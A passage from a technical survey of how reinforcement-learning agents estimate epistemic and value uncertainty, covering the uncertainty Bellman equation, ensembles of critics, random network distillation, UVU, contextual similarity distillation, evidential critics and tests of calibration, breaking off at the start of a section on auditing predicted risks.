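O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed that uncertainty can pass from later states to earlier ones in much the same way as value. They start from an agent with a distribution over possible environments. Each possible environment has its own mean rewards $\mu$ and transition probabilities $T$, and therefore its own Q-values for the agent's policy:

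$$Q(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s',a')$$

Value uncertainty is the variance of $Q(s,a)$ across these environments. The derivation has three steps:

1. The agent's beliefs about the present reward are independent of its beliefs about what comes later, so the variance of $Q$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ plus the variance of the sum.
2. The sum is an average over next states and actions, weighted by $\pi$ and the mean transition probabilities $\bar T$. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of the separate variances is an upper bound.
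3. Each of these variances involves a product of $T$ and $Q(s',a')$. If the two are independent, the variance of the product is $\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathbb{E}[Q^2] + \bar T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)$, and $Q^2$ cannot exceed the square of the largest possible value, $Q_{\max}^2$.

Putting these together gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar T(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s',a')$$

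$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\,\mu(s,a) + \gamma^2 Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,T(s' \mid s,a)}{\bar T(s' \mid s,a)}$$

The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality with an equality. Its solution is at least as large as the true variance in every state. The term $\nu$, which measures uncertainty, acts as the reward, so an agent can learn the solution with a second network trained on bootstrapped targets.

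Many earlier exploration methods added up standard deviations instead of variances. If the reward errors in a ten-step chain are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, their sum has a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Adding the ten standard deviations gives 1.0, about three times too much. In a simulation of such a chain, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that an agent using this sum took much longer to discover that a single-step alternative gave a higher reward.

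They also used the equation to guide exploration in DQN, replacing its random exploratory moves. The median score on 57 Atari games rose from 79% of the human baseline to 95%, or to 126% when each update covered 150 steps of uncertainty. They call this use a heuristic because Atari games don't meet the proof's assumptions, the policy keeps changing and the network only approximates $\nu$. The scores are evidence that the signal helps exploration, but they don't show whether it matches the variance.

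### An equation for the exact variance

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replaced the bound with an equation whose solution equals the variance. The law of total variance explains why it works. Draw one environment from the agent's beliefs, take one step in it, and record the value $V(s')$ that this environment gives to the state reached. The variance of the recorded number has two equivalent breakdowns:

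- By environment, it is the variance of each environment's average $V(s')$, plus the average variance within an environment.
- By next state, it is the variance of the mean values $\bar V(s')$ across next states, plus the average value uncertainty at those states.

The variance of each environment's average, multiplied by $\gamma^2$, is the value uncertainty at $s$ if the rewards are known. Equating the two breakdowns and solving for it gives

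$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \bar T}\left[U(s')\right]$$

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{s' \sim \bar T}\left[\bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s' \sim T}\left[V(s')\right]\right]$$

The step includes the policy's randomness. If the agent is also learning the rewards, the variance of the mean reward is added to the right-hand side of the equation for $U$.

In the local uncertainty $u$, the term $\mathrm{Var}[\bar V(s')]$ is the total uncertainty about the mean value of the next state, from both chance and ignorance of the transition probabilities. The subtracted term is the variance due to chance alone, averaged over the possible environments. Suppose $p$ is the unknown probability that the agent reaches a state worth 1 rather than a state worth 0. The total is 0.25 and the average due to chance is 0.20, so $u = 0.05$, as in the original Beta example.

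The local uncertainty can also be negative. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two payoffs, each with an unknown probability and an independent Beta(2,2) belief. Both payoffs have a mean value of 0.5, so the total term is zero. Within a typical environment, though, one payoff is better than the other, and the subtracted term is 0.025. The value uncertainty is therefore $0.81 \times (0.05 - 0.025) = 0.02025$. This is correct because the first state's value depends on the average of the two payoffs, where errors in the two beliefs partly cancel.

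The 2018 bound misses this cancellation, as does a tighter bound that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020. Luis and colleagues prove that the 2020 bound is exact only if chance plays no part in the next step or the agent already knows what the next states are worth. In their own four-state example, it gives 21.3 when the true variance is 15.7. The equations give the following results for the examples here, with $Q_{\max} = 1$ for the 2018 bound:

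| Situation | True variance | 2018 bound | 2020 bound | 2023 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain step to one unknown payoff | 0.0405 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 |
| Fair coin chooses between two unknown payoffs | 0.02025 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 | 0.02025 |
| Unknown $p$ chooses between values of 1 and 0 | 0.0405 | 0.162 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 |
| Ten undiscounted payoffs with the same unknown $p$ | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

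In the last row, all three equations give a tenth of the correct value, so the "upper bounds" are not upper bounds. This happens because the equations assume that the agent's beliefs about different states are independent, which is false when one unknown $p$ governs all ten payoffs. The standard deviations then add up, so the older exploration bonuses are correct in this case.

The equations also assume that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. Otherwise, the transition probabilities at $s$ would also affect the value of $s'$, and the two would not be independent. The usual remedy is to add the time step to the state, so that a second visit counts as a new state. This removes the loops, but both copies of the state still follow the same rules, which creates the kind of shared ignorance in the last row of the table.

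This limitation is serious for neural networks because they generalise. A driving agent that misjudges braking distance on one wet road will probably misjudge it on every wet road. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that function approximation introduces correlations between states and that they have no proof for that setting.

### What the looser bound costs

Luis and colleagues tested the equations as exploration signals, starting with small problems in which the agent could store a separate belief for every state. One was the grid that Osband and colleagues had used, where only an unbroken run of moves to the right earns the reward. The exact equation found the reward sooner than the 2020 bound and lost less reward along the way, for every grid size. The bound is exact in deterministic environments like this grid, but the exact equation probably still did better because the agent doesn't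 know at first that the grid is deterministic, and its initial beliefs allow for random moves.

The second problem had seven connected rooms, random moves 5% of the time, and states the agent could revisit. The exact equation again lost the least reward over 5,000 episodes. In both problems, a loose bound led to wasted exploration, because an agent that overestimates its epistemic uncertainty keeps returning to places it has already explored enough.

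These agents did not use the exact equation in full, because negative local uncertainties can produce a negative variance when the assumptions fail. Luis and colleagues therefore set a minimum local uncertainty of −0.05 in the grid and 0 in the rooms. In the coin example, a minimum of 0 would raise the answer from 0.02025 back to 0.0405, removing the whole improvement.

The evidence from continuous control is weaker. On a pendulum that earns reward only near the upright position, the exact equation beat the 2020 bound at all three noise levels. However, an agent that averaged its critics and had no exploration bonus was also highly competitive. Luis and colleagues say they cannot make broad claims from these results.

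Their extended paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), reports that the local uncertainty in control tasks was typically about 0.001, which is too small to train a network on easily. They replaced it with the variance of the critics' Q-values, which already includes uncertainty about later steps, and then summed this variance over later steps again. If the variance stays at $v$ along a long path, the network's output approaches $\gamma^2 v/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $49v$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

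This much looser number was the best exploration signal in four of six control tasks. It also did well as a penalty in offline learning, with an average score of 70.4 over 12 datasets, compared with 55.8 for the critics' plain variance and 48.8 for no penalty. The advantage disappeared when a pair of critics replaced each critic and training used the lower of their two values. The scores were then 70.2, 72.7 and 70.7, in the same order. An inflated number can therefore guide an agent well, but it should not be read as a variance, and an alarm threshold based on it would have to be set by testing.

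Agents that plan with a learned model also need to carry uncertainty through the plan. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2025) note that the search used by the AlphaZero and MuZero families of game-playing agents does not propagate the model's epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, they present a version that does.

### What an ensemble of critics estimates

A model-free agent such as DQN has only its critics, not a distribution over environments, and researchers disagree about what the spread between the critics estimates.

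Training the critics on a shared target removes differences in their estimates of later steps, so their spread reflects only local uncertainty. Clements and colleagues acknowledge this "one-step" limit but still find their epistemic estimate useful for exploration, because it identifies actions that the agent has rarely tried. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) trains ten tables of Q-values on targets from one main table, and a coin toss decides which tables are updated on each transition. It describes the tables' spread as proportional to the uncertainty in the value estimate. In the example with one familiar step, however, the spread would approach 0, although the value uncertainty is 0.0405.

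Separate targets preserve the disagreement between members. In the same example, the spread would therefore match the value uncertainty if the members' payoff estimates had a variance of 0.05. This is the main reason to regard such an ensemble as measuring value uncertainty, and Nguyen and colleagues still describe ensembles as estimating a distribution over Q-functions.

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) object to this description in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*. Bayesian regression treats its training labels as noisy measurements of the function it wants to learn, but a bootstrapped target is a noisy measurement of the result of applying one Bellman update to the current critic. If the frozen critic values the payoff at 0.9 when it is worth 0.5, every target for the first state is 0.81. A million transitions would make a Bayesian learner almost certain of 0.81, although the correct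 value is 0.45. Fellows and colleagues conclude that these methods learn a distribution over Bellman operators, the rules that turn one critic into the next, rather than over values.

Fellows and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps two sets of weights for each ensemble member. One set learns the result of the update quickly, and the other follows it slowly and supplies the targets. They prove that the procedure converges under certain conditions and that, with unlimited data, the distribution narrows to the true operator or the closest one the network can represent. The slow weights play the role of DQN's frozen copy, which earlier Bayesian accounts had not explained. They also show that the ensemble with randomised priors fits their framework, so they object more to its usual interpretation than to the algorithm.

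Fellows and colleagues tested an actor-critic version on two control tasks with rare rewards. It solved both tasks in all five runs, while a version without the slow weights solved neither. They take this as evidence that the usual interpretation leads to poor uncertainty estimates. But slow-moving targets also stabilise agents that make no use of uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't establish what the spread represents.

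Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) argue in *Successor Uncertainties* that an ensemble's spread equals value uncertainty if every member estimates the value of the same fixed policy. Each member then gives the policy's value in the environment implied by its own subset of the data. But each member of a bootstrapped DQN learns the value of its own preferred actions. If one member would turn left at a later junction and another would turn right, their values may differ because of the turn, even if both have learned the roads perfectly. After training, a designer can avoid this by freezing the policy and training new critics for it alone, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues did in their tests, though noise from the randomised priors can still enter the targets.

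Janz and colleagues also criticise the uncertainty Bellman equation as a tool for exploration. In their test problem, the agent must choose "up" $L$ times in a row, and the action that means "up" varies from state to state. O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent adds independent random noise to each action's value. Janz and colleagues prove that if the values start out symmetric, such an agent completes the sequence with probability at most $2^{-L}$ per episode, however accurate its variances are. For $L = 20$, this is about one in a million. Good exploration here depends on how errors in different states are correlated, which a separate variance for each state doesn't capture.

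Their alternative predicts how often each feature of the environment will occur later and keeps a distribution over the reward that each feature brings. If the ten payoffs with the same $p$ share one feature, the variance is $10^2 \times 0.05 = 5.0$, which is correct. However, the method treats the transition probabilities as known. If $p$ is instead the probability of reaching one known payoff rather than another, the method's value uncertainty is zero, so an alarm based on it would miss the agent's ignorance about where its actions lead.

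Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, observe that existing algorithms treat uncertainty in their targets differently. They unify several of these algorithms under one operator that acts on distributions, and prove that it is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two distributions closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. This helps with the worry that such methods may not converge, but it does not make the answer correct, since an ensemble with a shared target can also converge, but to a spread of zero.

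The spread of an ensemble's value predictions is a reasonable estimate of value uncertainty when the members have separate targets, the policy is fixed and the data are resampled. Changing any of these conditions changes what the spread measures, and using a large ensemble does not correct for this. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) aims to estimate value uncertainty without a full ensemble.

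### When an alarm needs value uncertainty

For an alarm, the difference between local and value uncertainty matters most when a familiar step is hard to undo. A driving agent might have used a slip road a thousand times but entered the tunnel it leads to only twice. An alarm based on local uncertainty would sound inside the tunnel, where stopping may be dangerous, whereas one based on value uncertainty could sound on the slip road, while the agent can still take another route. The discount factor limits how early this warning can come, because it reduces the effect of distant uncertainty on the current state's value uncertainty. If the agent can stop safely at any moment, local uncertainty is usually enough.

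Value uncertainty covers only later states that the critic has learned to connect with the present one. If the slip road always led to open motorway during training and a new diversion now sends it into a tunnel, value uncertainty on the slip road will be low, though local uncertainty may still rise at the tunnel entrance. Local uncertainty can also show where the unfamiliar part begins, whereas value uncertainty may stay high for a whole journey because of one unfamiliar stretch near the end. An agent with enough computing power could measure both, using critics with a shared target for local uncertainty and critics with separate targets for value uncertainty.

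The objection from Janz and colleagues about exploration matters less here, because an alarm can use the variance of one action at a time, but it applies again when the agent has to compare actions. If two routes both lead through the same unfamiliar tunnel, both values are highly uncertain, but the agent may be sure which route is better. An agent with an ensemble can detect this by subtracting each member's value for one route from its value for the other and measuring the spread of the differences. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives only the two separate variances, which are not enough to distinguish this case from one where the agent doesn't know which route is better.

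## Estimating ignorance with one network instead of many

An agent with an ensemble of 35 critics has to store and train 35 networks, and run all of them whenever it needs an uncertainty estimate. Letting the critics share layers saves time but is less reliable. For that estimate, the agent uses only the spread of the critics' predictions for the current state and action. Several methods estimate this spread with a single extra network, and others replace the critic with one that outputs its own uncertainty.

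### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published in 2019, uses two networks that never see a reward. The target network $g$ has random weights that stay fixed. The predictor $u$ starts from different random weights and trains to reproduce the target's output for every input $x$ in the agent's data, where $x$ is a state or a state and an action. The uncertainty estimate is half the squared error:

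$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(x) - g(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose the target outputs 2 for a familiar action and −1 for an unfamiliar one, and the trained predictor outputs 1.9 and 1.5. The estimates are then 0.005 for the familiar action and 3.125 for the unfamiliar one.

RND assumes that the predictor copies the target well where it has data and badly elsewhere. The correctors in DEVOTE rely on the same assumption when they learn to cancel a random prior. If the predictor generalised too well, the error would be close to zero everywhere and RND could not detect unfamiliar inputs.

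Random rewards cannot increase the error, because the target always gives the same output for the same input. For the same reason, the predictor may learn to match the target's output for a noisy action from one example, long before the agent has seen enough rewards to estimate the action's average reward.

RND is a local measure, so its error is small on a familiar slip road even if the road leads to an unfamiliar tunnel. A designer could train a second critic with the RND error as its reward, much as the uncertainty Bellman equation does. However, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* that this critic trains only on recorded transitions, so nothing determines its output for an action the agent never tried. The usual fix is to add the local RND error directly to the second critic's output.

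### A copying error that includes later steps

Zanger and colleagues propose a different solution, universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), which keeps the two networks but changes what the predictor learns. For each recorded transition, the fixed network supplies an artificial reward

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy would take in the next state. The predictor trains like an ordinary critic, with the bootstrapped target $r_g + \gamma\, u(s',a')$, and the uncertainty estimate is again half the squared difference between $u$ and $g$. The method is "universal" because both networks also receive a code for the policy or task, so one model can serve many policies.

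With this reward, $g$ itself satisfies the Bellman equation. If the data cover everything the policy will do, $g$ is the only solution and the predictor converges to it. If the policy leaves the data, many other functions fit equally well, and the predictor usually settles on one of those. For a recorded transition with no randomness, substituting $r_g$ into the target gives

$$u(s,a) - g(s,a) = \gamma\,\big(u(s',a') - g(s',a')\big)$$

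so an error at a later state carries back to earlier ones, shrinking by $\gamma$ at each step. Apart from its sign, $r_g$ is the effective reward that a randomised prior creates for an ensemble member when the real reward is zero.

Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which the recorded agent always took action $a$ and never tried action $b$. The policy considered here takes $a$ in the first two states and $b$ in the third. The starting values below are illustrative, and $\gamma$ is 0.7, as in the original.

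| State and action | Fixed $g$ | Artificial reward | Predictor $u$ | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third state, $b$ (never tried) | 3 | none | 1 (never updated) | 2.00 |
| Second state, $a$ | 1 | 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.1 | −1.1 + 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0.98 |
| First state, $a$ | 2 | 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 | 1.3 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = 1.02 | 0.48 |

The agent has often taken $a$ in the first state, so RND would give an error near zero there. But the UVU error is 0.48, because the policy will take an untried action two steps later. If the policy takes $a$ until the end of the chain, the final artificial reward is $g$, the predictor learns it exactly, and the errors at all earlier states are zero too.

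UVU also handles the case in which a fair coin decides between two unknown payoffs. The error at the first state is then the discounted average of two unrelated errors, so its expected square is half what it would be with one payoff. The exact equation of Luis and colleagues gives the same result.

However, UVU gives zero when the agent knows the values of two possible next states but not the probability $p$ of reaching one rather than the other, even though the agent's value uncertainty is above zero. UVU doesn't use the real rewards, so it also misses the uncertainty that remains after the agent has seen a few noisy ones. It detects gaps in the data along the policy's path, which are only part of value uncertainty.

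### What the infinite-width results prove

The main argument for trusting these errors is a proof that, for infinitely wide networks, they match the variance of an ensemble. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. How much training on one input changes the output for another then depends on a fixed similarity between the two inputs, called the neural tangent kernel:

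$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A single training point is enough to show why the match occurs. Let the training point be $x_1$, with label $y$, and let the query $x$ have a similarity of 0.8 to it, where each point's similarity to itself is 1. A network that starts as the random function $f_0$ ends up with

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + 0.8\,\big(y - f_0(x_1)\big)$$

The label adds the same $0.8y$ to every ensemble member, so the members differ only in $f_0(x) - 0.8 f_0(x_1)$. In RND the label is $g(x_1)$, and the error at the query is

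$$u(x) - g(x) = \big(u_0(x) - g(x)\big) - 0.8\,\big(u_0(x_1) - g(x_1)\big)$$

This is the same expression with $f_0$ replaced by the difference of two independent random functions, which has twice the variance. Half the average squared error therefore equals the ensemble variance. If the starting functions have a variance of 1 at each point and a correlation of 0.8, both equal $1 - 2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

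*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for RND with any number of training points. One of its corollaries omits the factor of a half, but the proof includes it. The UVU paper proves the corresponding result for bootstrapped targets, where the matching ensemble consists of critics with separate targets.

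The method also matches the precision of an ensemble's estimate. In practice, both networks have many outputs, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers, and the method averages the heads' squared errors. With $M$ heads, this average has the same distribution as the sample variance of $M+1$ separately trained networks. Its typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/M}$, which is 141% for one head, 38% for 14 heads (equivalent to a 15-member ensemble) and 6% for 512.

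The proofs are convincing, but the ensemble used for comparison is weak. Its members differ only in their starting weights, and such members can make similar predictions even far outside their training data, so matching their variance is not always desirable.

Infinitely wide networks also learn no features. The architecture fixes the similarity between two inputs, whatever the task, which is why heads that share all their hidden layers can behave like independent networks. A real critic learns which details affect the return. If an ensemble of driving critics has learned that billboards don't matter, its members would probably still give similar predictions when a new billboard appears, but an RND predictor has never trained on rewards, so its error might jump. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a small change in the image, such as a different traffic light, could greatly affect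 the return but hardly change the RND error.

Zanger and colleagues leave open how closely the results hold in networks that learn features. In their numerical test, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variance shrank sharply as the networks grew wider, but the networks had two layers and were trained on ten points with three input values each. The UVU proof also assumes a fixed policy, a fixed dataset and training that does not diverge, and it leaves out the frozen copy of the network that DQN uses for its targets. The first two assumptions suit a finished agent better than one that is still learning.

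The 2026 paper also changes the RND target so that the errors match Bayesian inference exactly, again at infinite width. An ordinary ensemble doesn't match it because the random starting functions follow one similarity measure and training follows another. The starting functions' measure includes only the last layer's share of the neural tangent kernel, so the modified target adds randomness to account for the earlier layers. Adding one head's error to an estimate of the mean then gives one random draw from the Bayesian prediction. An exploring agent could use these draws in place of randomly chosen ensemble members.

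### Agents that reject tasks they cannot perform

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in GoToDoor, a task from the MiniGrid suite of small grid worlds. The grid has four coloured doors, and the agent receives a code for one of six target colours. Each time it opens the right door, it earns a reward of 1, then moves to a random place and continues until 50 steps have passed.

The agents learned offline from recordings of a DQN agent that was competent only when the target door was on the south or west wall. For doors on the north or east wall, a fixed random network chose the actions. Most combinations of grid and target colour therefore appear in the recordings, but many appear only in failed attempts. An agent that tries to do better has to depart from the recorded behaviour after a few steps, so local uncertainty at the start is a poor guide.

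At the start of each test episode, the agent had to reject four of the six colours and then received one of the remaining two as its task. It rejected the four colours for which the value of its preferred first action was most uncertain. If each wall has one door and all the doors differ in colour, a perfect choice leaves the two tasks demonstrated in the recordings.

The baselines were a DQN agent that rejected tasks at random, ensembles with randomised priors, and RND with and without the patch for untried actions. The table gives average returns for three of the six grid sizes.

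| Agent | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| RND with the patch | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU, 512 heads | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the 35-member ensemble on small grids and did slightly better on most of the larger ones. Unpatched RND did worse than random rejection at every size, so it tended to keep the wrong tasks. One possible reason is that an agent driven by a random network often gets stuck, which fills the recordings with near-identical states and makes the failed tasks look familiar.

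Zanger and colleagues say UVU substantially reduces computation, but they publish running times only as a chart. The published layer sizes imply roughly 28 million weights for a 35-member ensemble and about 4.5 million for UVU, including the ordinary critic that still chooses the actions. Each of the other two UVU networks is more than twice the size of one ensemble member, because its 512 heads need a large final layer. UVU trains only two of its three networks, since the third is fixed.

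This is good evidence that UVU can rank tasks by value uncertainty as well as a large ensemble does. The scores are somewhat optimistic for every method, because they come from the best policy found during 100,000 training steps, and the researchers tuned the settings on the largest grid. The experiment does not test whether the size of the estimate is right. Its inputs were 35 numbers describing the whole grid, so it also provides little evidence about how UVU would perform on camera images. When the researchers varied network width, UVU's score changed much as the ensemble's did, which suggests that UVU does not need unusually wide networks.

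### Predicting similarity instead of error

Contextual similarity distillation (CSD), which Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, introduce, calculates the ensemble variance from a formula. If wide networks start from suitably chosen random functions, their variance after training on a dataset $X$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

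The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much of it the data removed. Computing the second term directly requires inverting a matrix with one row per training point, which is impractical for millions of transitions. But that term is also what a wide network would predict at $x$ if it were trained on the same data with each point's similarity to $x$ as its label. In the example with one training point, the label is 0.8, the network predicts $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ at $x$, and the variance is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$, as before.

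This would require a new network for every query, so CSD makes the query a second input. It trains one model $h(x,c)$ to predict the similarity between a training point $x$ and a context point $c$. At inference time both inputs are the query, and the estimate is $\Theta(x,x) - h(x,x)$. The single-query version is exact for infinitely wide networks, but the shared model is an approximation because training on one context can change the predictions for another. In practice, Zanger and colleagues use only the last layer's part of the kernel to save time.

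The context points need no labels. They can be training inputs, distorted copies of them, or raw data from where the system will operate. A driving agent could use footage of tunnels as context without anyone having driven in them. The footage would make the estimate of the agent's ignorance about tunnels more accurate, but wouldn't teach it to drive in them.

Zanger and colleagues trained image classifiers, each on one of four small datasets, and tested how well their uncertainty estimates identified distorted images and images from the other datasets. CSD had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.944 for RND and 0.940 for a 15-member ensemble. CSD's average rose to 0.982 with distorted training images as context and to 0.986 with unlabelled images from the test distributions, which are often unavailable to a deployed detector.

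The CSD estimate served as an exploration bonus in a 3D maze with a reward only at the goal. It was the only method tested that found the goal in all ten runs at each of three starting distances. Like RND, CSD is a local measure, so it would not be enough on its own for an alarm that has to cover later steps.

### Critics that output their own uncertainty

Deep kernel learning and evidential networks change the critic itself. Charpentier and colleagues built a DQN version of each and compared them with dropout and ensembles.

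In deep kernel learning, a neural network called the encoder turns the state into a short list of features, and a separate Gaussian process for each action predicts that action's value from those features. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar values, so its variance is small near the training points and grows with distance from them. With a standard bell-shaped kernel, a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free observation, the variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away.

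To keep the computation manageable, the method summarises the data with a limited number of learned points and trains them jointly with the encoder. It assumes that the encoder gives unfamiliar states unfamiliar features. If the encoder maps a tunnel to the same features as an open road at night, the Gaussian process will give both the same variance. Charpentier and colleagues' version outputs a single variance and does not estimate aleatoric uncertainty separately.

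An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over distributions. For a payoff of 0 or 1, it could output the $a$ and $b$ of a Beta distribution over $p$. For returns, Charpentier and colleagues use the Normal Inverse-Gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the mean and variance of a Gaussian. Their design, PostNet, has an encoder and a density model that estimates how common the state's features were in training. A count $n$, proportional to that density, then acts as the number of relevant observations. The network's predicted parameters $\chi$ are averaged with fixed prior values according to this count:

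$$\chi_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}$$

With a prior mean of 0, a prior count of 1 and a predicted mean of 10, the output is 9.9 for $n = 99$, 5 for $n = 1$ and almost 0 where the density is negligible. One run of the network gives both uncertainty estimates: the entropy of the predicted Gaussian for aleatoric uncertainty, and the entropy of the distribution over Gaussians for epistemic uncertainty.

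Juergens and colleagues (2024) object that evidential outputs do not faithfully represent epistemic uncertainty. In the payoff example, this can happen if the network outputs a Beta distribution and its loss is the average squared difference between the payoff and a value of $p$ drawn from that distribution. For a fair payoff and a predicted mean of 0.5, the expected loss is $0.25 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. This is 0.30 for Beta(2,2) and about 0.256 for Beta(20,20), so training always favours the narrower distribution, however many payoffs the agent has seen. If the loss uses only the mean of $p$, both distributions have an expected loss of 0.25, and the loss does not determine the width. A penalty on narrow distributions can prevent this narrowing, but the strength of the penalty then determines the reported uncertainty.

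This objection applies less to PostNet because its count depends on the density of the training data, so its epistemic uncertainty rises in unfamiliar regions by design. But the factor that converts density into a count is still a design choice, and doubling it roughly halves the reported variance of the mean. This choice matters if the agent treats the epistemic uncertainty as a variance or compares it with the aleatoric uncertainty, but not if an alarm only uses it to rank states and someone sets the alarm's threshold by testing.

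Both methods also treat bootstrapped targets as observed outcomes, so a familiar state that leads to an unfamiliar one will look well understood, as it does with RND.

### Choosing a method for a trained agent

A designer may already have a finished critic and not want to retrain it. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, developed a method for this situation. It replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights $\hat\theta$:

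$$\tilde f(\theta, x) = f(\hat\theta, x) + \nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta, x)^\top (\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The method makes several copies of this approximation, shifts each copy's weights randomly, and trains each copy to fit the original data again. The copies' predictions agree where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. The copies still form an ensemble, but it takes little compute to train because each copy starts close to a solution. The kernel comes from the trained network, so it includes the features the network has learned, which the infinite-width theory leaves out.

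On a dataset of protein measurements, the method took 1.4 seconds and an ordinary ensemble took 1,015. On a set of clothing images, it took 89 seconds instead of 1,587 and was slightly better at identifying images from another dataset (an AUROC of 0.904 instead of 0.876). These were all supervised tasks with fixed labels, which a critic doesn't have. If the copies all trained on the finished critic's targets, their spread would be local.

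RND, UVU and CSD can also be trained after the critic, because they learn from the agent's recorded experience rather than the critic's weights. UVU also needs the policy, but none of the three needs the recorded rewards.

| Method | What it trains | What it runs besides the critic | Later steps | Aleatoric estimate | Can follow training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of $K$ | $K$ critics | $K-1$ critics | With separate targets | If members are distributional | Only by training new critics |
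| RND | One predictor | Predictor and fixed network | No | No | Yes |
| UVU | One predictor | Predictor and fixed network | Yes | No | Yes, for a fixed policy |
| CSD | One similarity model | Similarity model and fixed network | No | No | Yes |
| Deep kernel learning | A new critic | Nothing | No | Not separately | No |
| Evidential network | A new critic with density models | Nothing | No | Yes | No |
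| Linearised copies | Several short refits | The copies | Untested for critics | If the critic is distributional | Yes |

For an agent that already has a quantile critic, UVU is the most attractive addition because it accounts for uncertainty at later steps and leaves the critic unchanged. However, the aleatoric estimate then comes from a single network, so it tends to be too high where the agent lacks data. UVU also has to be trained on the same transitions as the critic. DQN-style agents usually discard old transitions during training, and a UVU model trained only on the remaining ones may assign high uncertainty to states that the critic's earlier training data covered well.

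## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted

An agent can score well even if its uncertainty estimates are wrong, so the estimates need tests of their own. Aleatoric estimates predict how much returns will vary, so a designer can compare them with the returns from new episodes. Epistemic estimates, which predict the critic's errors, take more work to check.

### Comparing predicted quantiles with fresh returns

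A quantile critic's 5% and 95% quantiles form an interval that should contain 90% of returns. To test this, a designer runs the trained agent in new episodes, records the predicted interval at one state in each, and counts how many of the actual returns fall inside. Suppose 164 of 200 (82%) do. If the true coverage were 90%, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or 2.1 percentage points. The shortfall of 8 points is nearly four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

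The calculation assumes 200 independent returns. Successive states in one episode share almost all their later rewards, so 200 states from the same episode would provide little more information than one. The agent also has to follow the policy that the critic evaluates, without extra exploration.

Errors can cancel, so a 90% interval can contain 90% of returns even when the critic's estimates are wrong. If 9% of returns fall below the predicted 5% quantile and 1% lie above the predicted 95% quantile, the interval still contains 90%, but the critic underestimates how often returns are low. Coverage also averages 90% if it is 100% in quiet traffic and 80% in heavy traffic, and the two are equally common. Each quantile and each kind of situation is therefore worth checking separately.

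Checking only the mean of the predicted returns can miss errors in the rest of the distribution. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) compares predicted returns with simulated ones in a chain of states that gives a reward only at the end. With one of the training losses, the predicted distribution could collapse while its mean stayed about as accurate as the means predicted by critics that had learned the distribution well.

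### An audit of predicted risks

If a simulator can save and restore its state, a designer can collect thousands of returns from the same state. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, did this for QR-DQN, C51 and IQN agents on three MinAtar games, with 33 training runs in all. At each chosen state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest predicted mean returns and restarted the game 2,000 times for each, forcing that action first and then letting the agent play on.

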